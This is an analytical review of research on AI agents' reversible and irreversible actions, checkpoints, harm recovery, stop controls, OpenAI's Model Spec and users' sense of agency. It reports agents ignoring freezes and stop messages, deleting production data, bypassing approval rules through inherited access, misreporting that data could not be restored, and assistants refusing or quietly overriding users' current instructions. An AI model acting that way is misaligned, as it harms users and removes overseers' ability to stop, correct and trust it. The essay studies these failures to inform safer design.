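Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and define exact restoration more strictly. An action is restorable (R1) only if someone has recorded the previous state in full, the user or agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. R3 covers actions, such as changes to access rights, that are hard to recover from because recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. R4 covers irreversible actions, including any intended disclosure to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

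This table applies both schemes to the surveyor's five steps.

| Step | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the project files | No change | R0, no effect |
| Renames the draft | Reversible | R1, restorable |
| Saves a copy, then overwrites the report | Reversible | R1, if the software confirms the copy first |
| Books the courier | Compensable | R2, compensable at a known, limited cost |
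| Emails the client | Compensable | R4, irreversible |

The two schemes classify the email differently, and each classification fits a different mistake. A correction can almost fully repair an email that gives the wrong delivery date, but it cannot make the client forget another client's survey once she has read it. Both schemes assign classes in advance but use them at different times. Zhai and colleagues' agent uses them to work out a repair after the user has changed her request, when it is clear what is wrong with the email. Waghmare and Sufi use them to decide whether the agent should ask before it acts, when nobody knows yet which mistake it might be making. For that purpose, treating every email to an outsider as irreversible is safer, but it means interrupting the user over many harmless ones.

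Kang and colleagues also treat external side effects as irreversible, and they score a sequence of actions by its least reversible step. One irreversible email would therefore give the surveyor's whole sequence a score of zero, while the reversibility ratio would stay at 0.6. They tested a rule that refuses actions that can't be adequately undone. Average task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of customer-service work, and the scores did not measure how much harm the rule prevented.

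### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools in R0. The other 203 change something or disclose information, and they rated 115 of these (57%) irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable.

The authors drafted those labels with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, left two undecided and rated 148. His rating matched the draft for 75, was higher for 67 and lower for six. He was not an independent judge, because he co-wrote the paper and, for 139 of the tools, approved ratings proposed by an AI system, so the review does not show which set of labels is correct.

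Most of the disagreements were in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched the draft label for 28 of the 34 tools labelled R0 and 30 of the 34 labelled R4, but only 17 of the 80 in between. The draft called 31 tools restorable, and he agreed on only one. Reviewers can apparently distinguish reading a file from publishing one, but their judgement of whether a tool offers a true undo depends on what they assume about who might be watching and who can restore the data.

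Whether an action can be undone can also depend on circumstances that no label for the tool captures. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text, then tried to reopen them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain boxes, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in boxes with formatting. Closing a tab is a single action to an agent, but it was reversible in only some of these tests.

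In a replay of 2,158 recorded agent runs, using such labels to skip approval for easily reversed actions did not reduce the number of requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, a policy based on the labels would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule of asking before any change. The policy did catch more attacks. In the 29 runs where someone had planted instructions for the agent and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the resulting harmful action, the policy would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, and the simple rule in 18. All 11 extra catches came from treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible way to leak data. Nobody answered these requests, so it is unknown whether users would have refused the harmful actions.

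### What agent checkpoints restore

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent can return to. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision. Each checkpoint records the agent's context and the files in its workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the context, and adds the note.

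On 82 long engineering tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% with this checkpoint system and 62.2% when it could only continue from where it was. In one example, an agent using a smaller model ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files it was supposed to preserve. Without checkpoints, it later made new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals and it failed the task. With checkpoints, it went back to just before the error, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

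Restoring only part of an agent's state can be worse than restoring none of it. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the agent's context but not its files, the two no longer matched, and the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding.

These tasks suited the method because nearly everything that mattered was in the workspace. The system cannot undo network requests, calls to external services or anything else outside those files. In the surveyor's case, restoring a checkpoint from after step three would not cancel the courier booking or recall the email. An agent whose context predates the booking may even book a second courier. Its note to itself might prevent this, and Waghmare and Sufi mention another system, ACRFence, that records irreversible effects so that an agent does not repeat them by mistake after a restore.

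Long-term memory needs its own undo, because restoring the project folder will not remove a fact the assistant has stored, such as this client's preference for Tuesdays. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *ChronoMem* that rewinding a session in Google's Agent Development Kit does not restore external services or information stored for the user or the whole application. Their own system saves a copy of the agent's entire memory whenever it changes, and lets a user describe in ordinary language the state she wants back. It does not restore external services either.

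### What people want from a recovery

When the earlier state cannot be restored exactly, there may be several ways to repair the damage, and someone has to choose between them. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people make that choice. A language model wrote scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. The researchers first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare plans and explain their preferences. From the answers, they drew up a list of eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people then rated plans on these qualities and said which of two plans they would want the agent to carry out if the harm had happened to them. They made 1,130 such comparisons.

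People preferred plans that were fast and focused on the main problem. With the other ratings held equal, each extra point on a five-point scale raised the odds that someone chose a plan by about 29% for speed and about 28% for focus, but lowered them by about 27% for comprehensiveness. The other five qualities had no clear effect overall, although respect for the user's choices and good communication mattered more in some settings, such as mental health support.

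Participants were comparing written plans, and a thorough plan may have seemed slow or hard to carry out, so the negative result for comprehensiveness does not mean that people want an agent to leave damage unrepaired. One participant chose the plan that stopped the immediate harm and described the alternative as mostly paperwork. For the surveyor, the finding favours a new booking and a one-line correction over investigating every message the assistant has sent.

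The preferences also improved actual recoveries. The researchers trained a small model on the judgements and tested it on 50 computer tasks. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote recovery plans, the small model chose one, and Claude carried it out. The researchers estimate that people would prefer these recoveries to Claude's unaided ones 67% of the time. In one task, the agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public channel. It deleted the message, checked who still had access, shared the file in the right place and told the people concerned. This was a good recovery, but it could not undo the disclosure to anyone who had already opened the file.

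Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Li and colleagues interpret this disagreement as a real difference in values, though careless ratings or plans of similar quality could produce the same figure. If values do differ this much, an agent that has learned the average preference will still often choose a repair its user would not have chosen.

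## Do AI agents stop when told to, and can their mistakes be reversed?

An agent that follows its instructions and stops on request leaves less damage to repair. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He describes the Spec as a set of rules and thinks the constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier to compare with what an agent did.

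### What OpenAI wants its models to do

The Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, and OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain also covers vague requests, because an agent has to fill in missing details by itself while controlling its effects on the outside world. For example, if the surveyor asks her assistant to get the report to the client, she has not said which courier to use or whether the assistant may delete old drafts to free up space.

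Deleting those drafts would be a side effect, a change nobody asked for that the agent makes while pursuing its goal. In the new Spec, controlling side effects and telling the user about them is a "user-level" principle, so users can explicitly set it aside. It used to be at root level, which OpenAI reserves for its own instructions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also clarified its guidance on authorisation and on conflicts between goals. Mowshowitz regrets the move to user level, but he relays an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it changes little in practice. The move fits the idea that a person is the author of an action that carries out her decision. If the surveyor tells her assistant to clear whatever space it needs, the loss of the drafts is at least partly her doing.

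A related rule, still at root level, is that the model should treat side effects as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that mistakes a live system for a test could do real damage. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the revision followed growing scrutiny of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects, and there seems to be no good reason to limit it.

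In a new section of the revised Spec on human oversight, OpenAI also wants its models to support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, to make their own actions easy to follow, and to report signs that oversight has failed. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI adds that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. For example, if the surveyor has told her assistant never to email clients, it should not have another program email them.

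Such rules exist partly because models make mistakes. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) warned that a model might misread a request or follow malicious instructions hidden in a website. OpenAI asked the model to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. The 2026 version adds a reason that would apply even if a model never misread anyone. OpenAI argues that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

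The Spec also lets users change their minds, since a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank. Mowshowitz gives the example of a user who has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with her before ordering it, unless she acknowledges her earlier instruction when she asks. Mowshowitz would prefer to let people set rules for themselves that take real effort to lift.

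OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect these aims. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's 2025 Spec had already listed staying within bounds as a way to limit the harm from errors. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to the release notes reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

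### What 695 published incidents contain

The incident study by Wang and colleagues uses evidence from outside the companies. It draws on two public collections as they stood on 17 June 2026, the AIAAIC repository with 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database with 1,505. Both collect reports of harm or controversy involving AI systems and link to the press coverage. Wang and colleagues searched for the names of agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. The researchers checked each one against its linked reports and excluded 255, more than half because the system was not an agent.

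They define "agent" broadly. Of the 695 remaining incidents, they classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning the user was involved in every contribution the system made. Many of these concern chatbots and voice assistants. In the other 242, the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed.

The search also missed some relevant cases. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had not retrieved and found 23 that belonged in the study. If that sample is typical, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, about a third as many as it found. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omission affects the counts more than the categories.

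Two of the researchers described what went wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped the descriptions. The team revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds and ended with 12 types of failure. An incident can belong to several types. The same two researchers then classified 139 incidents independently to measure their agreement. The table shows the four types that concern a user's power to limit, stop or reverse an agent, with the kappa score for agreement on each.

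| Type of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control: no easy way to pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 | 0.85 |
| No timely intervention: the problem is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Failed intervention: an attempt to stop the agent or take over does not work | 42 | 25 | 17 | 0.91 |
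| No effective repair: nobody can undo, correct or make up for the result | 42 | 22 | 20 | 0.79 |

Agreement was high, but the two people who measured it had also helped write the definitions, so researchers new to the categories might agree less.

The counts do not show how often agents fail, because they come from published reports, and journalists have little reason to report that an agent stopped when its user told it to.

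The table's timing row shows the most striking contrast, with 54 of the 60 incidents involving high autonomy. In the few low-autonomy cases, the output usually reached its audience in the same step that produced it. For example, Apple's AI software sent a notification that a darts player had won the championship before the final had taken place. Someone could in principle intervene between the steps of an agent's work, but in these incidents the chance passed before anyone could act. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the contrast. The incidents span 2016 to 2026 and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so the difference may partly reflect newer products or what journalists chose to report.

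People were failing to stop automated systems before today's agents existed. A German man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at 2 am while he was out, and he could not stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged the speaker. A bot at an Australian telecommunications firm kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot could not recover the cost of the technicians it had already sent.

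### Four deletions

Four of the incidents involve deleted data, and the users' control failed at a different point in each.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live production database. The company's founder had declared a freeze on code and actions and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it ran destructive commands anyway, and he found out only afterwards. The agent also told him that it could not restore the data, but this was wrong, and a rollback worked. An agent's own report of the damage is therefore a poor guide to whether the damage can be undone, and a user who believes the report might give up on recoverable data.

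In about nine seconds, an AI agent deleted the production database of the firm PocketOS and all of its volume-level backups. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, from the hosting company Railway. The token was meant for managing domain names but also allowed the agent to delete production data. Even someone watching the screen would have struggled to understand what was happening in time to stop it. Useful precautions had to be in place beforehand, such as a token with narrower permissions or a backup that the token could not reach. PocketOS reportedly recovered its data later.

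The agent later wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". This apparent confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated it after the event.

In another case, the user had time to react. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment watched an OpenClaw agent begin deleting her Gmail inbox in bulk. She repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to terminate the process, by which time she had permanently lost more than 200 emails. A stop message works only if the agent reads it and changes course, whereas terminating the process ends the program regardless.

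The fourth user lost his data because of how the agent deleted it. Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing a single project's cache, a store of temporary files, when it ran a command that deleted an entire partition of the user's drive. The command bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. If the agent had moved the files to the recycle bin, the user could probably have restored most of them.

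Recovery depended on whether a copy of the data survived, not on how much the agent had deleted. Two companies recovered whole databases after agents deleted them, while the owners of an inbox and a home drive permanently lost data.

### Why a prohibition in a prompt is not a barrier

Wang and colleagues argue that limits like the Replit freeze fail because the user sets them through the same channel as her other instructions. They say a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against other requests and can violate. Suppose the surveyor writes "do not email clients". The model processes that sentence together with the task, the project files and everything else in its context. If it then generates an email anyway, the email tool will send it. If she disconnects the email tool instead, the assistant cannot use it, however the model interprets her instructions.

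The incidents show that agents broke prohibitions, but they do not show what happened inside the models, so "weighing" is an interpretation. Whether or not that interpretation is correct, nothing outside the model blocked the commands in the Replit case.

Training can give some instructions more weight than others, which is the purpose of OpenAI's chain of command. A model that reliably followed such a ranking would have obeyed the founder's freeze, which he never lifted. Better training may well make these failures rarer, but a user still cannot tell in advance which prohibition the agent will break, and for a production database even one failure may be too many.

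Permissions can fail as well. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to production systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. An agent therefore needs its own permissions, narrower than those of the person who delegates to it.

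Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a designer cannot add undo after the agent has acted, because it depends on what the action left intact. They conclude that reversibility depends on what the agent has permission to do. In one of their incidents, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. A backup on the user's computer would not have helped, and the member had no connection with the agent or its user. A designer could have prevented the harm by giving the agent no access to other people's bookings.

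The Replit and PocketOS recoveries qualify this argument a little. A copy of the data must still exist beforehand, but the user need not have arranged it or even know about it, because a hosting company may keep copies for its own reasons. These two firms were fortunate, and a user who cannot check what her provider keeps should not count on such copies.

The published incidents support the claim that lowering an agent's autonomy is not enough by itself to prevent failures. Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes, not whether it happens, because all 12 types of failure appear at both levels of autonomy. This stronger claim is less convincing because published incidents cannot show how frequent or serious each type of failure is at each level. Wang and colleagues also observe that if Operator could only have reported what it found, the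 journalist looking for eggs would have received a list, so less autonomy would have prevented the purchase in that case.

Wang and colleagues also explain why common safety tests would miss many of these problems. Such tests typically measure whether a model obeys a harmful request, resists malicious instructions planted in its material, or misuses its tools, but they don't vary the user's role. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the model and the task the same, varying how the agent is set up, and asking whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. For the OpenClaw problem, a tester could run the same deletion task many times, interrupting it sometimes with a message and sometimes by terminating the process, and count the emails deleted after each attempt to stop it. This would give a failure rate, which press reports cannot provide.

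### When the user changes her mind

When a user changes direction, an assistant may keep acting on what she wanted before. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies cases in which an assistant lets its understanding of a user, built up from earlier conversations, override her current instruction without her permission. Yang calls this relational schema lock-in. For example, the surveyor might have spent weeks telling her assistant that she wants to keep a difficult client. When she then asks for a letter ending the contract, the assistant might argue with her, refuse, or write a polite letter that only proposes a pause.

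Yang collected 118 public reports of assistants that drew on a user's history or resisted what the user wanted. In one, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused, listing the day's earlier attempts, pointing out that the user had already announced several "final" ones, and calling the requests procrastination. Some role-playing systems wrote the user's character as staying or consenting after the user had decided the opposite. Yang searched specifically for behaviour like this, so the reports show only that people have encountered it.

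In a second study, six models received controlled conversation histories followed by a conflicting instruction. The models broadly kept the positions they had formed earlier, but some resisted delivering what the user asked for, while others delivered something different. An assistant can therefore remember a user's old preference without imposing it.

Yang then compared the effects of resistance and substitution on 360 participants, who all had the same history and current instruction. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people completed the task, but the letters people did send matched the instruction. When the assistant substituted a different letter, almost as many people as usual sent something, but 75.0% sent the assistant's letter, which asked for a suspension. These included 11 people who said their final intention had been to cancel.

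For those 11 people, sending the letter did not carry out the decision they reported. The other senders' reasons are less clear, since some may have come to prefer a suspension after reading the letter and others may have gone along with it. The study also supplied the original instruction, and people might defend their own decisions more firmly. Still, the experiment shows that the final click gives a user less control than it seems to. She can veto the letter by not sending it, but only if she notices that it differs from what she asked for. An open refusal would take up her time, but she would know there was a disagreement.

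OpenAI's revised Spec includes a similar problem. A user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation in her email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should tell her what it found and ask whether to add a note to the order. OpenAI counts both ignoring the allergy and adding the note without asking as mistakes. Adding it silently would resemble a mild version of Yang's substitution, because the model would be using her history to change her order without her agreement.

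In the lava cake case, by contrast, the user asked the model to hold her to her earlier decision. Yang does not count such cases as lock-in, since a user can authorise an assistant to keep a lasting rule. An assistant therefore needs to know whether an earlier statement was a rule the user wanted it to enforce or only what she wanted at the time. If it cannot tell, it can ask her before acting.

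## Do people feel in control of what a system does on their behalf?

When an assistant asks before acting, the user decides whether it goes ahead, but she may still neither feel nor judge that the result was her own doing.

The feeling of agency comes with the action. When the surveyor types a letter and it appears on the screen, she feels that she caused it without having to work it out. She is most likely to notice the feeling when it weakens, such as when the computer lags behind her typing. The judgement of agency comes afterwards, when she considers what happened and decides whether she caused it. If a client asks who booked the courier, she has to think back to what she told the assistant.

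Researchers usually measure people's judgement of control with a rating scale. They can't measure the feeling of control this way, because anyone who answers a question about it is already making a judgement. Instead, they estimate it from how people perceive time.

### How time estimates measure the feeling

People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Patrick Haggard and colleagues reported this in 2002 and called it intentional binding. *The psychology of volition* describes their experiment, in which people pressed a button, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later, and reported when each event had happened. They placed the press slightly too late and the tone slightly too early. When magnetic stimulation of the brain caused an involuntary movement instead, the movement and the tone seemed further apart than they were.

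In a simpler method, interval estimation, people just say how long the delay was. In *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), Coyle, Moore and colleagues used it to study computer-assisted pointing. One trial went as follows:

1. The participant pressed a footswitch, and a red start area appeared in the middle of the screen.
2. She moved the cursor into it and waited for two green targets to appear, one on each side.
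3. She chose a target, set off when she was ready, and clicked on it.
4. The computer beeped 150, 400 or 700 ms later.
5. She estimated the delay between the click and the beep, believing that it could be anything from 50 to 950 ms.

If the real delay was 400 ms and she answered 350 ms, her error was −50 ms. One error means little, so researchers average the errors over many trials. A lower average indicates stronger binding and, on the usual interpretation, a stronger feeling of agency. Coyle and colleagues consider interval estimation less robust than the older method, in which people read the times off a fast-moving clock. They recommend using it to compare conditions rather than to measure how much binding occurs in any one of them.

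### Does binding measure agency or perceived causation?

People might perceive two events as closer together in time whenever they think one caused the other, even if nobody acted intentionally. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* describes this as an ongoing debate. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* supports the causal explanation, arguing that early comparisons of voluntary and involuntary movements used flawed methods and that later experiments found a comparable effect without any intended action. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* proposes that once someone judges that an action caused a tone, the delay she perceives shifts towards the delay she expects between the two. In this model, the same shift occurs when the movement is involuntary.

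People seem to perceive a shorter delay before an event when they cause it themselves than when someone else does. In an experiment with children and adults, *The developmental profile of temporal binding* found that delays between two events seemed shorter when either the participant or the experimenter caused the second event than when the events were unrelated, but the odds of a higher estimate were 26% greater when the experimenter acted than when the participant did.

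It is less clear what a person's own action adds to the feeling of control. One theory is that the feeling arises when the brain predicts the effect of a movement and compares the prediction with what happens. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (Desantis, Hughes and Waszak, 2012) casts doubt on this theory. It found that binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time, did not depend on whether people could predict which effect would follow. Bergström and colleagues (2022) also note that it is unclear whether objective measures like binding and people's own ratings measure the same kind of control.

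Binding is best treated as a sign of how closely a person connects an action with an event. It is useful for studying automation because automation may weaken that connection, but weak binding alone does not prove that someone feels no control.

### What happens when the computer does more

Coyle and colleagues varied how much the computer helped 24 people reach the targets. At the mild and medium levels, it pulled the cursor towards the nearest target, but only while the person was moving the mouse. At the high level, the cursor kept moving to the target even if the person stopped. Each participant completed 36 trials at each level.

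| Help from the computer | Average error in estimating the delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.78 ms |
| Mild | −16.32 ms |
| Medium | +9.93 ms |
| High | +4.53 ms |

The only statistically clear difference between neighbouring levels of help was between mild and medium. Coyle and colleagues suggest there may be a tipping point below which a computer can help people without reducing their sense of agency. Participants' comments indicated that they had noticed even the mild help, so noticing it was apparently not enough to weaken binding.

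The evidence for a tipping point is weak. Average errors changed by about 26 ms between mild and medium help, while the standard deviation between people was around 80 ms, and the overall test of the four levels only just reached significance. The computer was also extremely unlikely to misidentify the target someone wanted. People might lose the feeling of control sooner with an assistant that sometimes moves toward the wrong target.

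Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used a more realistic task. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. When another aircraft appeared on their path, someone or something had to change the heading. The autopilot's share of the work varied:

- *Full operator control.* The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel, and pressed a button to engage it.
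- *Automatic decision.* The autopilot chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
- *Automatic decision and setting.* The autopilot chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- *Full automation.* The autopilot did everything while the participant watched.

Participants then saw a message saying whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and estimated how long the message had taken to appear. The real delay was 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms. After nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

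With each step towards full automation, participants judged the delay to be longer and gave themselves less credit for the manoeuvre. At the shortest delay, however, automation made no clear difference to their time estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies between tasks.

They also found a strong correlation between each person's time estimates and ratings, averaging −0.84, and concluded that binding closely tracks explicit judgement. But each correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation. Any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly over four points, even if they measured different things.

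The three levels with a button press make the fairest comparison because the last physical action was the same in each. Among these, binding was weaker when the autopilot had done more of the work beforehand. Under full automation, participants pressed nothing and timed the delay from a light and a sound, so some of the difference between this level and the others may come from timing a different event.

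This loss may make people worse at supervising automation. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* mentions a proposal that losing the sense of agency is one reason operators struggle to retake control when automation fails. Berberian and colleagues did not test this, and they left it to future research to determine whether people who feel more in control also perform better.

### Giving a command to a computer

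The pilot in these experiments shares a task with the autopilot, whereas a person using an AI agent more often gives an instruction and waits. In 2014, Roland Pfister and colleagues studied a similar arrangement between two people. A leader pressed a button, a follower responded by pressing another, and the second press caused an effect. The leader showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the final effect.

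Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, replaced the follower with a computer. In their first online experiment, participants pressed a key, which caused a beep, then a synthetic voice spoke a direction and a square moved that way. In half the trials, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. After each trial, they estimated one of the three delays between these events.

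The 35 participants showed binding for the beep but no clear sign of it for the voice. They perceived the delay between the voice and the movement as longer than it was. Choosing the direction made no detectable difference.

Didion and colleagues worried that the computer in this design was responding to a beep instead of directly to the person, and that participants had no reason to care where the square went. Their second experiment removed the beep and made the task a game, in which a ghost-like character moved left or right to win or lose ten points. They analysed data from 47 people.

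This time binding occurred for the computer's voice, with an average error of −41.9 ms. The average error for the character's movement was +30.6 ms, which was not clearly different from zero (p = 0.059). Again, choosing the direction had no detectable effect on binding.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 4, how far they felt they had caused the character to move. They mostly rated themselves as the cause when they had chosen the direction and won points, but mostly did not when the computer had chosen, whether they won or lost. Giving a specific command therefore changed how people judged the outcome, with no detectable change in their feeling of control.

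If this applies to AI agents, the surveyor might feel that she made her assistant reply "booking a courier" but not that she made the van arrive. If she had named the firm and the day, she would probably still judge that she caused the delivery. This is less clear if she had only asked the assistant to get the report to the client. An assistant is meant to choose what its user would want, whereas the computer in the experiment chose at random.

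The result for judgement is more secure than the result for feeling. Before testing for binding, Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of each delay's length, then analysed the errors that remained. In an ordinary regression, these errors average zero over all the trials, so a negative figure means that a delay seemed short compared with others in the experiment, not necessarily that it seemed shorter than it was. The researchers report a similar pattern in the original errors, which makes this less worrying. But one delay ended with a spoken word and the other with a moving character, and no group timed the same events without having given a command, so some of the difference may come from the events themselves.

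The second experiment also does not show whether people accept that they caused a bad outcome by giving a specific command, as the surveyor would have done if she named the wrong delivery day. When participants could choose, they went for the points in 99.23% of trials, so Didion and colleagues discarded the few trials in which someone chose to lose.

Participants played a simple game for points, unsupervised, on their own computers. Didion and colleagues say they cannot prove that the findings apply to personal agents or to remote surgery. They still recommend that designers who want users to take responsibility encourage them to stop and reflect, perhaps by adding deliberate friction, though they did not test whether a pause changes anyone's judgement.

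### Would a veto or an undo restore the sense of agency?

Few experiments seem to have added or removed a veto or an undo and then measured people's sense of agency, and none of the experiments above did. The claim that these controls make people feel like the author of an action is mostly inferred from studies of automation level.

The third level of the flight task came closest to giving participants a veto, because the autopilot prepared the manoeuvre but could not carry it out until they pressed the button. Participants had a stronger sense of agency there than when they only watched, but a weaker one than when they set the heading themselves. Approving a proposal may therefore restore part of the sense of agency that people lose when they delegate. But the task gave participants little reason to refuse, so the result is better evidence about the effect of pressing "approve" than about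 the effect of being free to refuse.

Some evidence suggests that having alternatives itself strengthens people's feeling of control. *Social Agency as a continuum* describes an experiment by Barlas and Obhi in which binding increased steadily with the number of keys people could choose from, even though every key had the same effect. A veto adds the option of refusing, so it might strengthen the feeling a little, but choosing between keys is very different from deciding whether to block a booking.

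It is harder to measure whether people feel in control when they have a veto but don't use it. If the surveyor lets the ten-minute window for blocking the courier run out, she presses no key, so the usual test of binding, which measures how close in time an outcome seems to a key press, does not work in its normal form. She may still judge that she caused the booking, because she knew about it and let it happen. The delays in these experiments were also all under three seconds, so for an agent that works for an afternoon, it is probably more realistic to restore this judgement than to restore binding.

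Undo comes too late to change how the original action felt. If the assistant deletes a paragraph and the surveyor presses undo, she will probably feel that she restored the paragraph, but not that she deleted it, since only the undo was her own voluntary action with an immediate effect. Deciding not to use undo could affect her judgement more. If she reads a new paragraph by the assistant, knows she can remove it and leaves it in, she has made a decision about it. Coyle and colleagues asked in 2012 how long people take to recover their sense of control after a system misreads their intention. Researchers could investigate this by repeating the pointing task from that study with deliberate system mistakes and giving only some participants an undo.

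There is some more direct, though weak, evidence about limits that users set beforehand. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. Participants reported more agency when the user controlled the robot's programming. A third party's involvement in programming or operating the robot reduced their sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. They also tended to give agency a higher priority as tasks became riskier. The participants were young, 18 were women, and they had little everyday experience with robots. If the finding extends to software, the surveyor may care less about how much her assistant does alone than about who wrote its rules.

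### Feeling in control of what one did not cause

A control could restore both the feeling and the judgement without giving the person any real power. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* sets out three conditions from the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of how people come to believe that they caused an action: the person has an intention before the action, the intention fits the action, and the intention seems to be the most likely cause. All three can hold even when something else caused the action.

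Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman demonstrated this with other people's arms in *Vicarious Agency* (2004). A participant stood in front of a mirror with her arms hidden under a smock. A helper stood behind her and reached forward through the sleeves, so the helper's arms appeared where hers should have been. The helper then followed 26 recorded instructions, such as waving with the right hand. Sixteen participants heard each instruction as the helper carried it out, and 17 heard nothing.

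Participants who heard the instructions rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, although they had none. The others gave a rating of 2.05. The effect was modest, since 3.00 is below the middle of the scale, and the arms did not look or feel significantly more like their own. In a second experiment, participants who heard the instructions also had a stronger skin response when a rubber band snapped against the helper's wrist. Instructions that came after the movements did not produce the sense of control.

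In an earlier experiment by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, described in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, a participant shared a computer mouse with a second person who was secretly working with the researchers. Together they moved a cursor over a screen full of objects. The participant heard words through headphones, some of which named objects on the screen. On certain trials, the second person forced the cursor to stop on a named object. According to a later summary by Wegner and colleagues, thinking of the object beforehand was enough to give participants a sense that they had stopped the cursor intentionally.

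The shared mouse made it hard to tell who was doing what. Even when the second person let them stop the cursor freely, participants rated their intention at only 56 out of 100 on average. The experiment therefore shows only that people can be mistaken when the cause is unclear, not that they usually are.

People who work with an AI agent will often be unsure whether they or the agent caused something. Wegner and colleagues cite a study by Aarts, Custers and Wegner in which people tried to stop a square moving across a screen, while the computer could also stop it. People claimed more authorship of the stop if the researchers had primed them with the position where the square would stop. In the same way, a surveyor who presses "stop" just as her AI assistant finishes a task may believe that she stopped it.

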